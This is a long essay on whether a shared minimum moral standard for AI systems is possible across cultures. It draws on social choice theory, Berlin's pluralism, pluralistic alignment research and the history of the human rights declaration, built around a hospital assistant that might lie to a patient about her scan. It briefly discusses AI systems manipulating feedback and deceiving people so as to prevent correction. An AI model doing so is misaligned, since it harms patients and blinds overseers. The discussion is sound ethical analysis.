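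Suppose you are choosing a rule for the hospital's assistant without knowing whether you will be the patient, one of her sons or her doctor. You also don't know whether your family tells its sick members everything or nothing. If the assistant may falsely say that the scan is clear, you could be deceived against your will. If it must read out every result, you could hear news you very much wanted not to hear. Having the hospital ask patients beforehand how much they want to know protects you from both, so it seems the safest choice, though the question will frighten some people.

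To choose a rule for a patient whom nobody has asked whether she wants to know, you have to compare the harm of being deceived with the harm of hearing bad news. How people compare them depends partly on their moral beliefs, which the veil of ignorance hides, and partly on their attitudes to risk. Rawls thought that people choosing principles for a whole society should protect themselves against the worst position they might end up in, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they should maximise their average prospects. If most patients were happier not knowing, someone following Harsanyi might permit the lie, while someone following Rawls might forbid it to protect the few who would be devastated to discover it.

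Another difficulty, Gabriel points out, is that people would choose different principles for a personal assistant, a commercial service and a public one. They would have to choose separately for each kind of system, or settle for the few principles that suit every kind. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to the whole device, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. It can give people a reason to think a rule is fair, but it can't bind them, because they never consented to it.

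### Counting people's actual views

Voting lets real people consent to a standard, which imaginary choosers can't do for them. Social choice theory studies how to combine individuals' views into a collective decision, based on what people actually want or believe. Gabriel describes two ways to use it. An AI system could continually collect people's preferences and work out the response that fits them best overall, or people could discuss and vote on the principles themselves. He sees serious problems with the first, since people's preferences are often inconsistent and change with the wording of a question, and maximising their total satisfaction ignores who gets what. Voting on principles can make them legitimate, which matters more when AI systems make decisions on a national or international scale.

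But a fair vote can fail to produce an answer. Imagine three equally large groups deciding what the assistant should do when a patient asks about her scan:

- The first group cares most about the patient's knowledge. It would have the assistant tell her or, failing that, refer her to her doctor, and it likes leaving the decision to her family least.
- The second group wants a person to break the news. It prefers referral, then the family's decision, and it likes having the assistant tell her least.
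- The third group wants the family to decide. Its second choice is to have the assistant tell her, because a referral would frighten her without informing her.

Two groups prefer telling to referral, two prefer referral to the family's decision, and two prefer the family's decision to telling. Whichever rule the hospital adopts, a majority would prefer another.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved more generally that, when there are three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking and also meet three mild conditions. The group must prefer one option to another if everyone in it does, its ranking of any two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two, and no individual may dictate the result. Gabriel accepts that there will probably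 never be a perfect system, and treats designing a workable one as an art.

A minimum standard avoids part of this problem because voters only have to accept or reject each rule, not produce a complete ranking. They still have to decide how large a majority a rule needs and whether to count people or countries. Counting people would give India and China together more than a third of the votes, while counting countries would give Tuvalu as many votes as India.

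### Treating people's claims fairly

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and the philosopher Geoff Keeling explain further why the process has to be fair. Two popular goals for AI are to follow human intentions and to be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling argue that neither gives enough guidance when an AI system deals with several parties. In the hospital, the patient, her sons and the managers all have intentions, and a son who fears suicide would say that honesty is harmful. They also argue that neither goal shows how to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. They would align AI with principles that come from a fair process, while allowing for variation between contexts.

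*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) considers principles that would set out what each party can rightly claim. It favours choosing these principles through fair public deliberation and accepts that they may vary somewhat with local customs.

People can be treated fairly even when their claims differ in strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that takes up Gabriel's 2020 proposal, uses the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. When several people need one hospital bed, a weighted lottery can give each a chance in proportion to their claim. A lottery would not help with the scan, because people don't want an assistant to decide at random whether to lie.

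A sick woman's sons have a strong claim to comfort her and take part in her care. I think they have a much weaker claim to control what she learns about her own body, because she has to live with the decisions she makes in ignorance. A fair process could grant the first claim without the second. But people who see illness as the whole family's affair would dispute that the second claim is weaker, so the argument depends on finding a process that they also consider fair.

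### How much would ten cultures have in common?

In a simple model, let Aᵢ be the set of rules that culture i can accept. If a minimum standard needs unanimous acceptance, it consists of the rules common to all these sets, A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ, so its content depends on which rules each culture refuses.

Suppose ten cultures consider 20 candidate rules, and each culture accepts each rule with probability 0.9, independently of the others. All ten accept a given rule with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, so we should expect them all to accept about 7 of the 20 rules. Exactly nine accept a given rule with probability 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.387, so the expected number of rules that at least nine cultures accept is 20 × (0.349 + 0.387), or about 14.7.

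Letting one culture dissent more than doubles the length of the standard, but between seven and eight of its rules would then bind a culture that rejects them. Unanimity also gets harder with more cultures. With 20, we should expect 2.4 unanimous rules, and with 50, probably none. According to *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Marketing for Social Good*, a review of 84 published documents on AI ethics also found no principle that appeared in all of them, though 73 mentioned transparency.

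It is unrealistic to assume that refusals are independent, because cultures that share a religion or a legal tradition tend to reject the same rules. Some rules are also easier to accept than others. For example, more cultures will accept a ban on helping to poison a well than a rule about telling patients bad news. The table keeps average acceptance at 90% and changes only how the refusals are distributed.

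| Pattern of refusals | Rules that all ten accept | Rules that at least nine accept |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, as above | 7.0 | 14.7 |
| Everyone accepts ten easy rules; each culture accepts each of the other ten with probability 0.8 | 11.1 | 13.8 |
| All ten cultures reject the same two rules | 18 | 18 |
| Each culture rejects two rules that no other culture rejects | 0 | 20 |

The same average acceptance is compatible with anything from no shared rules to 18. Researchers therefore can't learn much from the average alone about how long a shared minimum could be, and also need to find out which rules each culture rejects.

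### Who speaks for a culture?

The model treats each culture as if it had one opinion. Among the Korean Americans in the Los Angeles survey, opinions differed by age. If a majority decides, a rule requiring disclosure is outside their set when everyone votes but inside it when the oldest don't. Governments and religious leaders might give different answers. Cohen notes that every ethical tradition has competing versions, whose supporters argue about which is best. According to the Carnegie Council, participants in Taylor's workshop thought that excluding whole social groups from a culture's internal discussion would defeat the discussion's purpose. Discussions of rules about diagnosis are most likely to leave out patients, since families often speak for them.

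We could require each rule to have majority support in every subgroup, such as the young, the old, patients and relatives. This would protect people whom their own community ignores. But each subgroup we add can only shorten the list of shared rules or leave it unchanged.

Cultures also change what they accept. Cohen's example is the Catholic Church, which traditionally taught that "error has no rights" but then, at the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s, defended religious freedom on the basis of human dignity. Anyone looking for common ground in 1950 would have had to leave religious freedom out. Cohen therefore rejects basing human rights on what traditions already share. He would first work out a standard that is reasonable on its merits, and then see whether each tradition can find its own reasons to support it.

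In the model's terms, he is asking what Aᵢ could contain after reflection, not only what it contains now. This makes agreement more likely but harder to check, because outsiders can always claim that a tradition's members would agree with them if they understood their own tradition better. To support that claim, outsiders would need to find people within the tradition who make the argument themselves.

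### What general wording gives away

Drafters who can't agree on a rule often make it more general. For instance, "answer patients' questions truthfully" might become "respect patients", which the sons could accept as easily as "treat people humanely". If broader wording raised the probability that each culture accepts a rule from 0.9 to 0.98, the expected number of unanimous rules in the independent model would rise from 7 to about 16.

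But each culture would then have accepted its own reading of the rule, so together they would have agreed to forbid only what the rule forbids on every reading. The drafters would again have an intersection, this time of forbidden actions, and it may be no larger than before. Gabriel quotes a similar warning from the AI ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, who hesitated to celebrate agreement on principles that hide deep disagreement.

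Someone also has to decide what a standard requires where its wording leaves that open. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely settle concrete cases. Developers often train AI systems on the judgements of annotators, people who choose the better of two responses. Razeghi cites findings that in a substantial portion of these comparisons, the principles conflict or favour neither response. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators to judges and argues that current methods give them too much discretion, without scrutiny. Governments could therefore agree on a standard and still leave most of its practical meaning to a developer's annotators.

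A narrower rule, such as the ban on telling a patient her scan is clear when it isn't, also covers less so that more people will accept it, but everyone can see what it leaves out.

### Do people have to be free and equal first?

Gabriel acknowledges that the political theories he draws on start from the conviction that people are free and equal. Many people would contest that. Some think a mother's place in her family matters more than her freedom to choose, or that elders' judgement should count for more than that of the young. If the method assumes they are wrong, they have little reason to trust its results.

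Daniel Bashir otherwise admires Gabriel's work, but in *some notes on value alignment* he presses this point, observing that Gabriel starts from liberal-democratic categories. He contrasts them with the philosopher Yuk Hui's account of *tianxia*, in which a government was legitimate because it fitted the cosmic order rather than because its procedures were fair. He also worries that whoever runs the procedure has a great deal of power, because he thinks there is no neutral ground when people's basic commitments are incompatible.

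One reply, from Cohen's work on human rights, is that people can accept a standard without accepting the view of persons behind it. Confucians, for example, see people mainly as members of relationships that give them duties, rather than as choosers of their own ends. People who are enslaved, arbitrarily imprisoned or destitute can't reliably fulfil those duties, so the duties themselves give them grounds to demand protection. The same argument could apply in a hospital, where a mother who doesn't know that she is seriously ill can't prepare her family for her death or settle what she owes them.

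Cohen's Islamic argument rests on two points. Human interpretations of God's law are distinct from the law itself and can be mistaken, and the final judgement of people's sincerity and conduct belongs to God. A Muslim who accepts both points has a religious reason to extend basic rights to people who seem to hold false beliefs. Cohen doesn't claim that his interpretations of Confucianism and Islam are the best ones, and he leaves that argument to Confucians and Muslims.

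I find this reply convincing as a defence of the standard, but less so as a defence of the procedure. Anyone who organises a vote or imagines a veil of ignorance has to decide whose interests count, and no such decision is neutral. But the procedure could use a weaker premise than Gabriel's, such as Cohen's requirement that a society give due consideration to the interests of all its members. This doesn't commit the society to equal political rights or to valuing individual choice highly.

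Even the weaker premise rules out some views, such as that a servant's suffering doesn't matter. But a procedure that ignored servants would also rest on a moral premise, which its defenders would have to justify to the servants. The sons in the hospital could reject individual autonomy altogether and still agree that their mother's interests count. They would then disagree with the staff about what is good for her and who can best judge it, and she may have views on both.

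## Whether a fixed minimum is compatible with value pluralism

The sons and the staff could agree that the woman's interests count and still find that her interest in the truth conflicts with her interest in avoiding terror. Value pluralists expect such conflicts to be permanent, yet a fixed minimum forbids an AI system from doing certain things, whatever else is at stake. To accept a fixed minimum, a pluralist needs to explain where its limits come from and what should happen when two limits conflict.

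### Berlin's common human horizon

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, did more than anyone to make value pluralism well known. According to the New York Review of Books, he never stated the theory completely but always rejected the idea that all genuine human values form a harmonious whole. For example, a society may have to give up some liberty to get more equality.

Berlin didn't think pluralism made him a relativist. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he argued that people's ultimate ends are many but not unlimited, because they all lie within a common human horizon. A modern reader can understand why Homer's warriors cared so much about glory without wanting to live as they did. In an earlier essay, Berlin imagined a man who pushes pins into people and sees no difference between that and pushing them into tennis balls. Berlin thought we would consider this man deranged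 rather than conclude he had unusual values.

One argument for a minimum standard is that people can understand the values of distant cultures only because everyone shares certain needs and purposes. These must include some concern about pain and death, since we can't make sense of a society that has none. Every culture's morality therefore contains some reason to object to pointless cruelty, so a minimum standard can forbid it everywhere.

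The argument doesn't establish much more, because people can understand values they ought to resist. Berlin detested Nazi values, but he could see how people who believed enough falsehoods might come to hold them. Those values were inside the human horizon, so a minimum that allowed everything inside it would allow Nazi values too.

Isaiah Berlin was a value pluralist, but he still thought some acts should be forbidden. *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) describes rules that people have accepted so widely and for so long that a normal person could not break them without revulsion, such as those against torture, punishment without trial and ordering children to denounce their parents. Berlin later wrote that the first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering. A pluralist can accept these limits, but they don't follow from pluralism alone. They also require a moral judgement about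 how much suffering matters.

### Does a minimum rank values that nobody can rank?

Many pluralists think that some values are incommensurable, meaning they cannot be measured on a common scale. But a rule that an assistant may never deceive a patient seems to rank honesty above kindness in every case. Critics have raised the same difficulty about readings of Berlin that give survival and basic rights priority over everything else, because if survival always outweighs artistic achievement, the two are comparable.

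A pluralist can reply that a prohibition rules out an act without ranking the values for and against it. If an assistant may not falsely tell a patient that her scan is clear, the staff can still be kind to her in other ways. The rule may forbid the best available act in a rare case, and a pluralist should admit that this is a loss. But an assistant that decided for itself whether each family's story justified an exception would probably make worse mistakes than one that followed the rule. This defence depends on how well AI systems judge such stories, so it could weaken as they improve.

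*AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* (Lehrer, 2025) draws a more restrictive lesson from Berlin. Lehrer, who heads the R Street Institute, an American think tank, opposes any single moral code for all AI. He points out that medical ethics requires a doctor to confess an error, while a lawyer advising the same doctor must tell him to keep quiet, and neither code is wrong. Yet he keeps bright-line legal rules against acts such as murder and child abuse. He wants the law to regulate what AI systems do, not what they appear to think. That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, which acts mostly by producing words, as when the assistant tells the woman that her scan is clear.

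Lehrer also warns that if all systems share the same safety parameters, one design flaw could spread through billions of them. That is a good reason for developers to build and test their safeguards independently, but not to disagree about whether AI should help make nerve agents.

### When two rules in the minimum conflict

In any situation, each rule permits some actions and forbids others. A system can meet the whole minimum only if there is at least one action that every rule permits.

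Prohibitions rarely conflict, because a system can usually comply with all of them by declining to act. An assistant that must not deceive a patient or reveal his results can say, "I can't discuss your results, but I can call your doctor." Requirements to act conflict more easily. Suppose the minimum requires the assistant to keep patients' confidences and to warn anyone whose life is in danger. If a patient confides that he means to kill his brother, the assistant has to break one rule or the other.

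A minimum that included only prohibitions would avoid this, but an assistant that ignored a patient who had just taken an overdose would meet that minimum.

If minimum standards include requirements to act, they must specify which rule gives way when two conflict. Five rules can be ranked in 120 ways and ten in more than 3.6 million, and people who accept every rule may still disagree about the ranking. If preventing serious harm comes first, a woman's sons can get the assistant to deceive her by persuading it that the truth might drive her to suicide. If honesty comes first, the assistant may not lie to a violent husband who asks whether his wife is on the ward, even if he would take a refusal to answer as a yes.

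Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that AI should help people to flourish as well as keep them safe, but describe avoiding harm as the easier goal to justify, whatever values are at stake. This is more plausible for some harms than for others. Their safety categories range from chemical weapons to discrimination, misinformation and illegal content. A nerve agent kills people in the same way everywhere, but countries differ on what counts as discrimination and which content is illegal.

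Berlin thought that people must set priorities in the light of each situation, and that no ranking is final. A wise doctor might be able to do this, but with an AI system, the model, its developer or the hospital would have to make the judgement.

The standard could solve part of the problem without ranking its rules by saying that a system must not break any rule when it has an option that breaks none. This would rule out the sons' request if the doctor can tell their mother the truth with a nurse beside her and arrange enough support to make suicide unlikely. Countries could then rank the rules differently for cases where every option breaks a rule, and still share a standard for all other cases. How much they shared would depend on how often such conflicts arise, which developers could estimate by testing systems on realistic cases.

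### Three ways for an AI system to serve people who disagree

Pluralistic alignment research tries to design AI systems that serve people with differing values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralism, and a fixed minimum applies at a different point in each.

A system can present the range of reasonable answers. The roadmap calls this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public treats as acceptable. If someone asks whether doctors should tell the family first, the system sets out the main positions and the reasons for each. Sorensen and colleagues allow an answer to count as reasonable if a significant part of the population agrees with it, so a popular answer could qualify even if it recommends something the minimum forbids.

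An AI assistant can describe a view that the minimum standards forbid it to act on. For example, it may explain why some families think it is right to lie out of love, as long as it doesn't tell the lie. Instructions for making a nerve agent are an exception, because the instructions themselves are dangerous. A range of views also doesn't help a patient who asks what her scan shows, because that is a question of fact.

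A steerable system adopts an outlook that someone has chosen for it, and a fixed minimum limits how far anyone can steer it. Lehrer describes two services that resemble such systems. Magisterium AI gives moral guidance within Catholic teaching. Rebbe.io draws on rabbinic sources and discusses Jewish dietary law in great detail, but won't recommend a kosher restaurant.

A fixed minimum should also take account of who is guiding the AI system. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that a user has authorised from goals that someone else imposes on her, and they want "individual users and communities" to decide what a system pursues. But a user and her community may want different things. If a hospital sets its assistant to a family-centred outlook, a patient who never chose that outlook needs some protection from it.

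The roadmap's remaining form, distributional pluralism, is the hardest to combine with a minimum. A distributional system gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Suppose a survey asks what the assistant should do when a patient asks about a scan that shows cancer. Sixty per cent say it should refer her to her doctor, 30% say it should tell her that she has cancer, and 10% say it should tell her that the scan is clear. The minimum forbids the last answer. If the developer removes it and rescales the rest, the first answer rises to 66.7% and the second to 33.3%. The system no longer represents that population, because it overstates support for the two remaining answers and leaves out the 10% who chose neither.

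More generally, if a share *q* of the population gives forbidden answers, the developer divides each remaining share by 1 − *q*. This moves a fraction *q* of the probability to other answers, which is 10% in this example. The distortion is small when few people favour what the minimum forbids. But if the minimum ruled out the answer that 60% gave, the other two would rise to 75% and 25%, and a view that 30% of people hold would look like the view of a large majority.

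Rescaling isn't the only option, but none of the alternatives restores the original distribution.

| What the system does with the forbidden answer | Refer her | Tell her | Say the scan is clear | Decline to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives it as often as the population does | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Removes it and rescales the rest | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Declines to answer in its place | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |
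| Uses those people's second choice, if all of them prefer referral | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

The overall figure can also hide who loses representation. If a population of 1,000 includes a minority community of 100, and 50 people in that community and 50 of the other 900 favour the lie, removing the answer leaves half of the community without representation on this question, compared with fewer than 6% of everyone else. The community may well see the minimum as other people's morality.

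How much this conflict matters depends on what the system is for. A researcher who asks what people think should hear about the 10% who favour the lie, and a minimum needn't prevent that. But a hospital assistant that matched the distribution of opinion would in effect choose at random whether to lie, telling one patient in ten that her scan was clear. People who favour the lie presumably want it only for patients whose families have asked for it. So the minimum conflicts most sharply with distributional pluralism when matching the distribution would be a poor way to decide what to do.

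### If people never come to agree

A minimum could grow into a complete shared morality if people who knew more and reasoned better would eventually agree. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, call the assumption that they would agree the Axiom of Rational Convergence, and recommend that AI research do without it. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. They see the axiom behind Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI system would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

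Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate. Geometers can keep the postulate and describe a flat plane, or change it and describe a curved surface. Similarly, researchers can build a theory of AI safety with or without assuming convergence, and should choose the theory that suits the world they live in.

They give several reasons for doing without it. Many moral disagreements persist among well-educated, well-informed people with plenty of time to think. People also rely on inherited practices without understanding why they work, which suggests that cultures change partly through means other than argument. And societies hold together despite these disagreements, through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. People may obey a rule they dislike because they respect the procedure that produced it, because the state enforces it, or because obeying suits them.

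Leibo and colleagues challenge the idea of a minimum standard most strongly when they conclude that people can't tell which of their own moral judgements other cultures also accept. They reason that children learn widely shared moral rules (Walzer's thin morality) together with local customs, in the same vocabulary, and that the people around them punish breaches of both in the same way. American physicians' policies on telling patients they had cancer fit this account quite well. The doctors who hid diagnoses in 1961 and those who disclosed them in 1979 could all have thought that they were following ordinary decency.

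This is a good reason to distrust a minimum that a philosopher or a company has worked out from conviction alone. It is a weaker reason to doubt that shared judgements exist, because researchers can compare cultures even if introspection can't reveal what they have in common. The claim about introspection is also open to dispute. The psychologist Elliot Turiel argued that even young children distinguish morality from convention, for example by saying that hitting would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it. Leibo and colleagues think cross-cultural research has refuted Turiel's account, but they address it in a footnote that cites a review.

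Persistent disagreement is also weaker evidence against the axiom than it looks, because the axiom concerns ideal conditions, which nobody has observed. Supporters of coherent extrapolated volition can add that under this approach an AI system would act only where people's wishes would coincide, so it wouldn't force agreement on anyone. But someone would have to estimate where those wishes coincide, and would do so from within a particular culture.

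A minimum doesn't require people's values to converge, since they could disagree forever about how to live and still all object to poisoning wells. Ranking its rules still requires care. Leibo and colleagues cite research suggesting that many cultures place sacred values above survival, so a standard that always put preventing death first would favour the cultures that don't.

### What local norms leave of a minimum

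Leibo and colleagues would judge AI systems by their appropriateness, meaning how well their behaviour fits the conventions, norms and institutions of a particular setting. A mildly offensive joke might be fine from an assistant that helps comedians write but unacceptable from one that answers technical support questions. They recommend giving systems more information about their settings, letting communities shape the norms, correcting systems through continual feedback, and dividing control among overlapping authorities.

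This scheme keeps something like a minimum. The company that provides a general model would maintain basic safety guardrails, and other developers would adapt the model to particular settings. Communities could customise their systems only within broader social constraints. Leibo and colleagues also accept that pluralistic societies often depend on condemning extreme acts, such as war crimes, but they regard these condemnations as products of history that people defend for practical reasons, rather than as timeless values. A company could enforce the same ban on either view, but the difference would matter if a community rejected the ban. On Leibo and colleagues' view, the ban's defenders could say that it helps people to live together, but not that the community had overlooked a moral truth.

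Leibo and colleagues don't specify what the guardrails should contain, but their reliance on feedback suggests part of an answer. Feedback corrects an assistant only if someone notices a failure and can object to it. Neither a patient who wrongly believes her scan is clear nor a murder victim will complain. So a minimum is most useful against conduct that prevents its own correction, such as deceiving people, killing them or stopping them from complaining. To counter AI systems that manipulate feedback, Leibo and colleagues propose drawing it from many sources, but this wouldn't help the patient if her sons, her doctor and the hospital had all agreed to deceive her.

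What is appropriate in a setting also depends on whose expectations define it. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) borrows economists' distinction between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. He argues that an AI system is always aligned with someone in particular, and can suit one principal while failing another. For example, an assistant that keeps the ward quiet may serve the hospital well but the patient badly.

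LaCroix also argues that the values of humanity as a whole can't guide an AI system, because people share effectively no specific preferences, and ideals such as justice and welfare are too abstract to serve as its objective. This is a strong argument against using shared values as a goal, but a minimum standard requires less agreement. Two election candidates who want opposite results can both object to an assistant that helps people poison their rivals.

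LaCroix's account gives another reason to define "the user", who might be the hospital that bought the system rather than the patient or her family. He also expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general and affect a wider range of people. He contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, which has the narrow, well-defined task of predicting protein structures. If he is right, a hospital could agree on fairly detailed rules for its own assistant, but a minimum for general-purpose models would have to be shorter.

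### Whose values does a minimum carry?

Decolonial critics argue that colonial hierarchies outlasted the empires, including the habit of treating European ideas as universal and everyone else's as local. On this view, a global minimum, however short, would carry the values of the companies and governments that wrote it and make those values appear neutral. Leibo and colleagues agree that even minimal constraints reflect their designers' assumptions about how an AI system ought to behave.

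Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, makes a related criticism from anthropology, arguing that "human values" often means Western values in practice. She asks why technical skill should entitle machine-learning researchers to define values for other societies. She says anthropologists once made the same mistake when they classified peoples for colonial administrators and assumed that one culture's logic applied to everyone. She thinks AI research is now about where anthropology was in 1920.

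Her discussion of personhood shows how a minimum could fail by omission. She finds that AI datasets represent a person as a separate individual and a community as a collection of individuals. In Ubuntu, an African philosophy, rights and responsibilities belong to people's shared life. A minimum written around "the user" might protect each person's medical records and still allow an assistant to recite a sacred story that only a community's initiates may hear. The drafters could add a rule to fix this, but only if someone from the community pointed out the omission.

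But she mainly criticises inferring people's values from their behaviour and then optimising an AI system for those inferred values. She calls this "thin alignment" because it strips values of the context that gives them meaning. A prohibition doesn't depend on that practice, so this part of her criticism applies less to a minimum than to a complete design.

In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025), a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, proposes "cultural co-genesis", in which cultures develop shared values through dialogue as equal authors from the start. An idea of fairness might, for example, draw on distributive justice, Confucian harmony and Indigenous reciprocity. Younas rejects both imposing one culture's values on the rest and treating each culture's morality as closed to the others.

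Younas believes this has already begun. In a database of more than 100 AI ethics frameworks, he finds that themes such as fairness and privacy recur across regions. Many frameworks refer to or echo one another, which he takes as a sign of dialogue. Later drafters could equally have copied the most influential documents, as a decolonial critic would expect.

He also argues that in many traditions, the arrival of a powerful new being is a moral test or a renewal rather than a catastrophe. If so, people from those traditions might see less need for strict rules about human control of AI. But one of his examples is the Dajjal, a great deceiver in Islamic tradition whom believers must resist, so that story also gives a reason for caution.

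Younas offers co-genesis as an orientation without setting out a procedure, which leaves open what happens if the dialogue ends without agreement or if one of the supposedly equal authors also owns the model. Co-genesis would still answer the complaint of the religious leaders who wanted to help create Küng's global ethic rather than only sign it.

### Dissenters inside each culture

Younas doesn't discuss people who disagree with those who speak for their culture. If outsiders must accept whatever a community decides about its AI systems, its dissenters have no outside protection from its most powerful members. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin made this argument about minority rights in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997). She warned that group rights can strengthen men's control over women, and that a group's spokesmen are often its older men.

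Everyone around the woman in the hospital might want her to be told that her scan is clear, but outsiders who tolerate this out of respect for her culture are siding with her sons.

Decolonial critics raise the serious objection that colonial governments often claimed to be protecting women from their own communities, and used the claim to justify ruling over both. A minimum standard could similarly justify outside control if foreign regulators decided when a community's members needed protection.

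It therefore helps to write the rule as a right in Taylor's legal sense, which the protected person can invoke or waive. If a patient is entitled to a truthful answer or an honest referral when she asks about her scan, she can choose whether to ask, and no inspector has to decide what her culture ought to value.

Small children, people with severe dementia and people who are too frightened to ask can't use a rule that depends on their asking. To protect them, a minimum has to forbid some conduct whether or not anyone complains. Whoever drafts these prohibitions would need to consult dissenters as well as community leaders, and shouldn't expect the dissenters to agree with each other. One woman may want protection from her sons' decisions, while another may resent a rule that stops her sons from deciding for her.

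## What shared standards for states and companies have achieved

Governments have already written moral standards meant for every society. The best known is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in December 1948. Its drafters needed a text that Catholics, communists, Confucians and Muslims could all vote for, even though these groups had no common philosophy to base it on. Later agreements left governments and companies some room to apply a shared rule in their own way. This history is good evidence of what people who disagree will sign, but weaker evidence of how they act after signing.

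### Agreeing on rights without agreeing why

In 1947 UNESCO, the UN's new agency for education, science and culture, ran a survey to find the philosophical principles behind human rights. The anthropologist Mark Goodale describes the survey in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). UNESCO sent out between 150 and 170 questionnaires and received about sixty replies. Mahatma Gandhi answered that rights come from duties well done. Lo Chung-Shu, a Chinese philosopher, wrote that Chinese thinkers had seldom discussed rights as Western ones did, but had long accepted that a people may overthrow an oppressive ruler. The British critic Herbert Read doubted that universal rights exist.

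The French philosopher Jacques Maritain wrote the introduction to the book of replies that UNESCO published in 1949. He recalled a meeting where someone was astonished that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They said they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why". Maritain thought such a practical agreement was possible and worth having, but he expected the disagreement to return as soon as people had to decide how one right limits another.

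Goodale's account makes it doubtful that the remark explains how the declaration came about, though people often quote it that way. The UN's Commission on Human Rights, chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt, was drafting the declaration. When its members considered UNESCO's report in December 1947, most of them apparently hadn't known about the survey, and some were angry. They voted 8 to 4 against circulating the report. United Nations records preserve a friendlier account from UNESCO's representative, who told the Commission that the two staffs had been in continuous contact and that the UN had asked UNESCO for comments. On either account, the replies are evidence of what some sixty thinkers and institutions could accept, not of what governments could.

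The drafters followed Maritain's advice, whether or not they knew of it. Brazil wanted the first article to mention that people are made in God's image. P.C. Chang, the Chinese delegate, argued against putting one tradition's theology into a text for everyone, and the drafters left out both God and nature as the source of rights. They also changed wording that left people out. Malay Mail (2023) credits Hansa Mehta, an Indian campaigner for women's rights, with replacing "All men" with "All human beings" in the same article.

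### The anthropologists' objection

The American anthropologist Melville Herskovits thought it was a mistake to declare universal rights. His 1947 "Statement on Human Rights" began as a response to UNESCO's survey. According to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020), he argued that "universal" rights would encode European and American ideas about individuals and private property, and would serve empires. The worry had some basis, since colonial powers ruled much of the world at the time. He wrote in a personal capacity, but the association's journal printed the statement, and people later took it for more or less the profession's official view.

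Other anthropologists immediately noticed a difficulty in Herskovits's position. He wanted respect for every culture, but he also wanted to be able to condemn governments that conquer or oppress, so he suggested appealing to the deeper values of the people living under them. Julian Steward, another American anthropologist, replied in 1948 that this exception destroyed the rule. If outsiders may decide which of a society's values are the deep ones, they are still judging that society.

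The association has since changed its position. Its members voted in 1999 for a declaration that defended human rights, and its 2020 statement treats these rights as inherent in human existence. But it still describes earlier written versions of them as culture-bound. Anthropologists now mostly argue about how to interpret rights and who should do it, so Herskovits's complaint about who writes them still applies, even though the association has rejected his conclusion.

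### Forty-eight votes and eight abstentions

A committee of the UN General Assembly spent 81 meetings on the draft of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the autumn of 1948, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. In the full Assembly, 48 of the UN's 58 members voted in favour, none voted against, eight abstained, and Yemen and Honduras were absent.

Only Saudi Arabia's abstention looks like a disagreement between cultures. South Africa abstained because of the provisions on racial discrimination, and the Soviet Union and its allies wanted more emphasis on economic and social rights. Saudi Arabia objected to equal rights for women and to the right to change one's religion, but it did not speak for all Muslim countries. Pakistan voted in favour, and its foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, defended the right to change one's religion by appealing to the Quran.

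The vote also left out most of the people whom Herskovits worried about, because their colonial rulers held the seats. The 48 governments that voted yes would be about a quarter of the UN's 193 members today. The declaration placed no legal duty on them, and governments took another 18 years to agree on the two treaties that turned most of its contents into binding law.

### The dispute over "Asian values"

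By 1993 the former colonies could speak for themselves, and some of their governments wanted to reopen the question. Asian ministers met in Bangkok that spring to prepare for a world conference on human rights. Their *Bangkok Declaration* accepted that human rights are universal, but added that they must be considered in a changing international context, "bearing in mind the significance of national and regional particularities" and of different histories, cultures and religions. It also gave states the primary responsibility for protecting rights. Leaders such as Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew and Malaysia's Mahathir Mohamad made the cultural argument more bluntly, contrasting "Asian values" such as family, order and respect for authority with Western individualism.

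Asian human rights groups had gathered in Bangkok at the same time. *Overview*, by the Japanese human rights centre HURIGHTS OSAKA, describes the fear that governments would insist on an Asian version of human rights. The groups issued their own statement beforehand, and Green Left's *Human rights* reports that they denied that international support for rights in Asia encroached on anyone's sovereignty. In 1998 activists went further in the Asian Human Rights Charter, reproduced in HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Our Common Humanity* (1998), calling the theories of Asian values "a thin disguise" for authoritarianism. Nobody had elected the activists, and many of the governments hadn't faced a free election either, so neither side could show that it spoke for Asians. But their disagreement shows that Asia had no single position for outsiders to respect.

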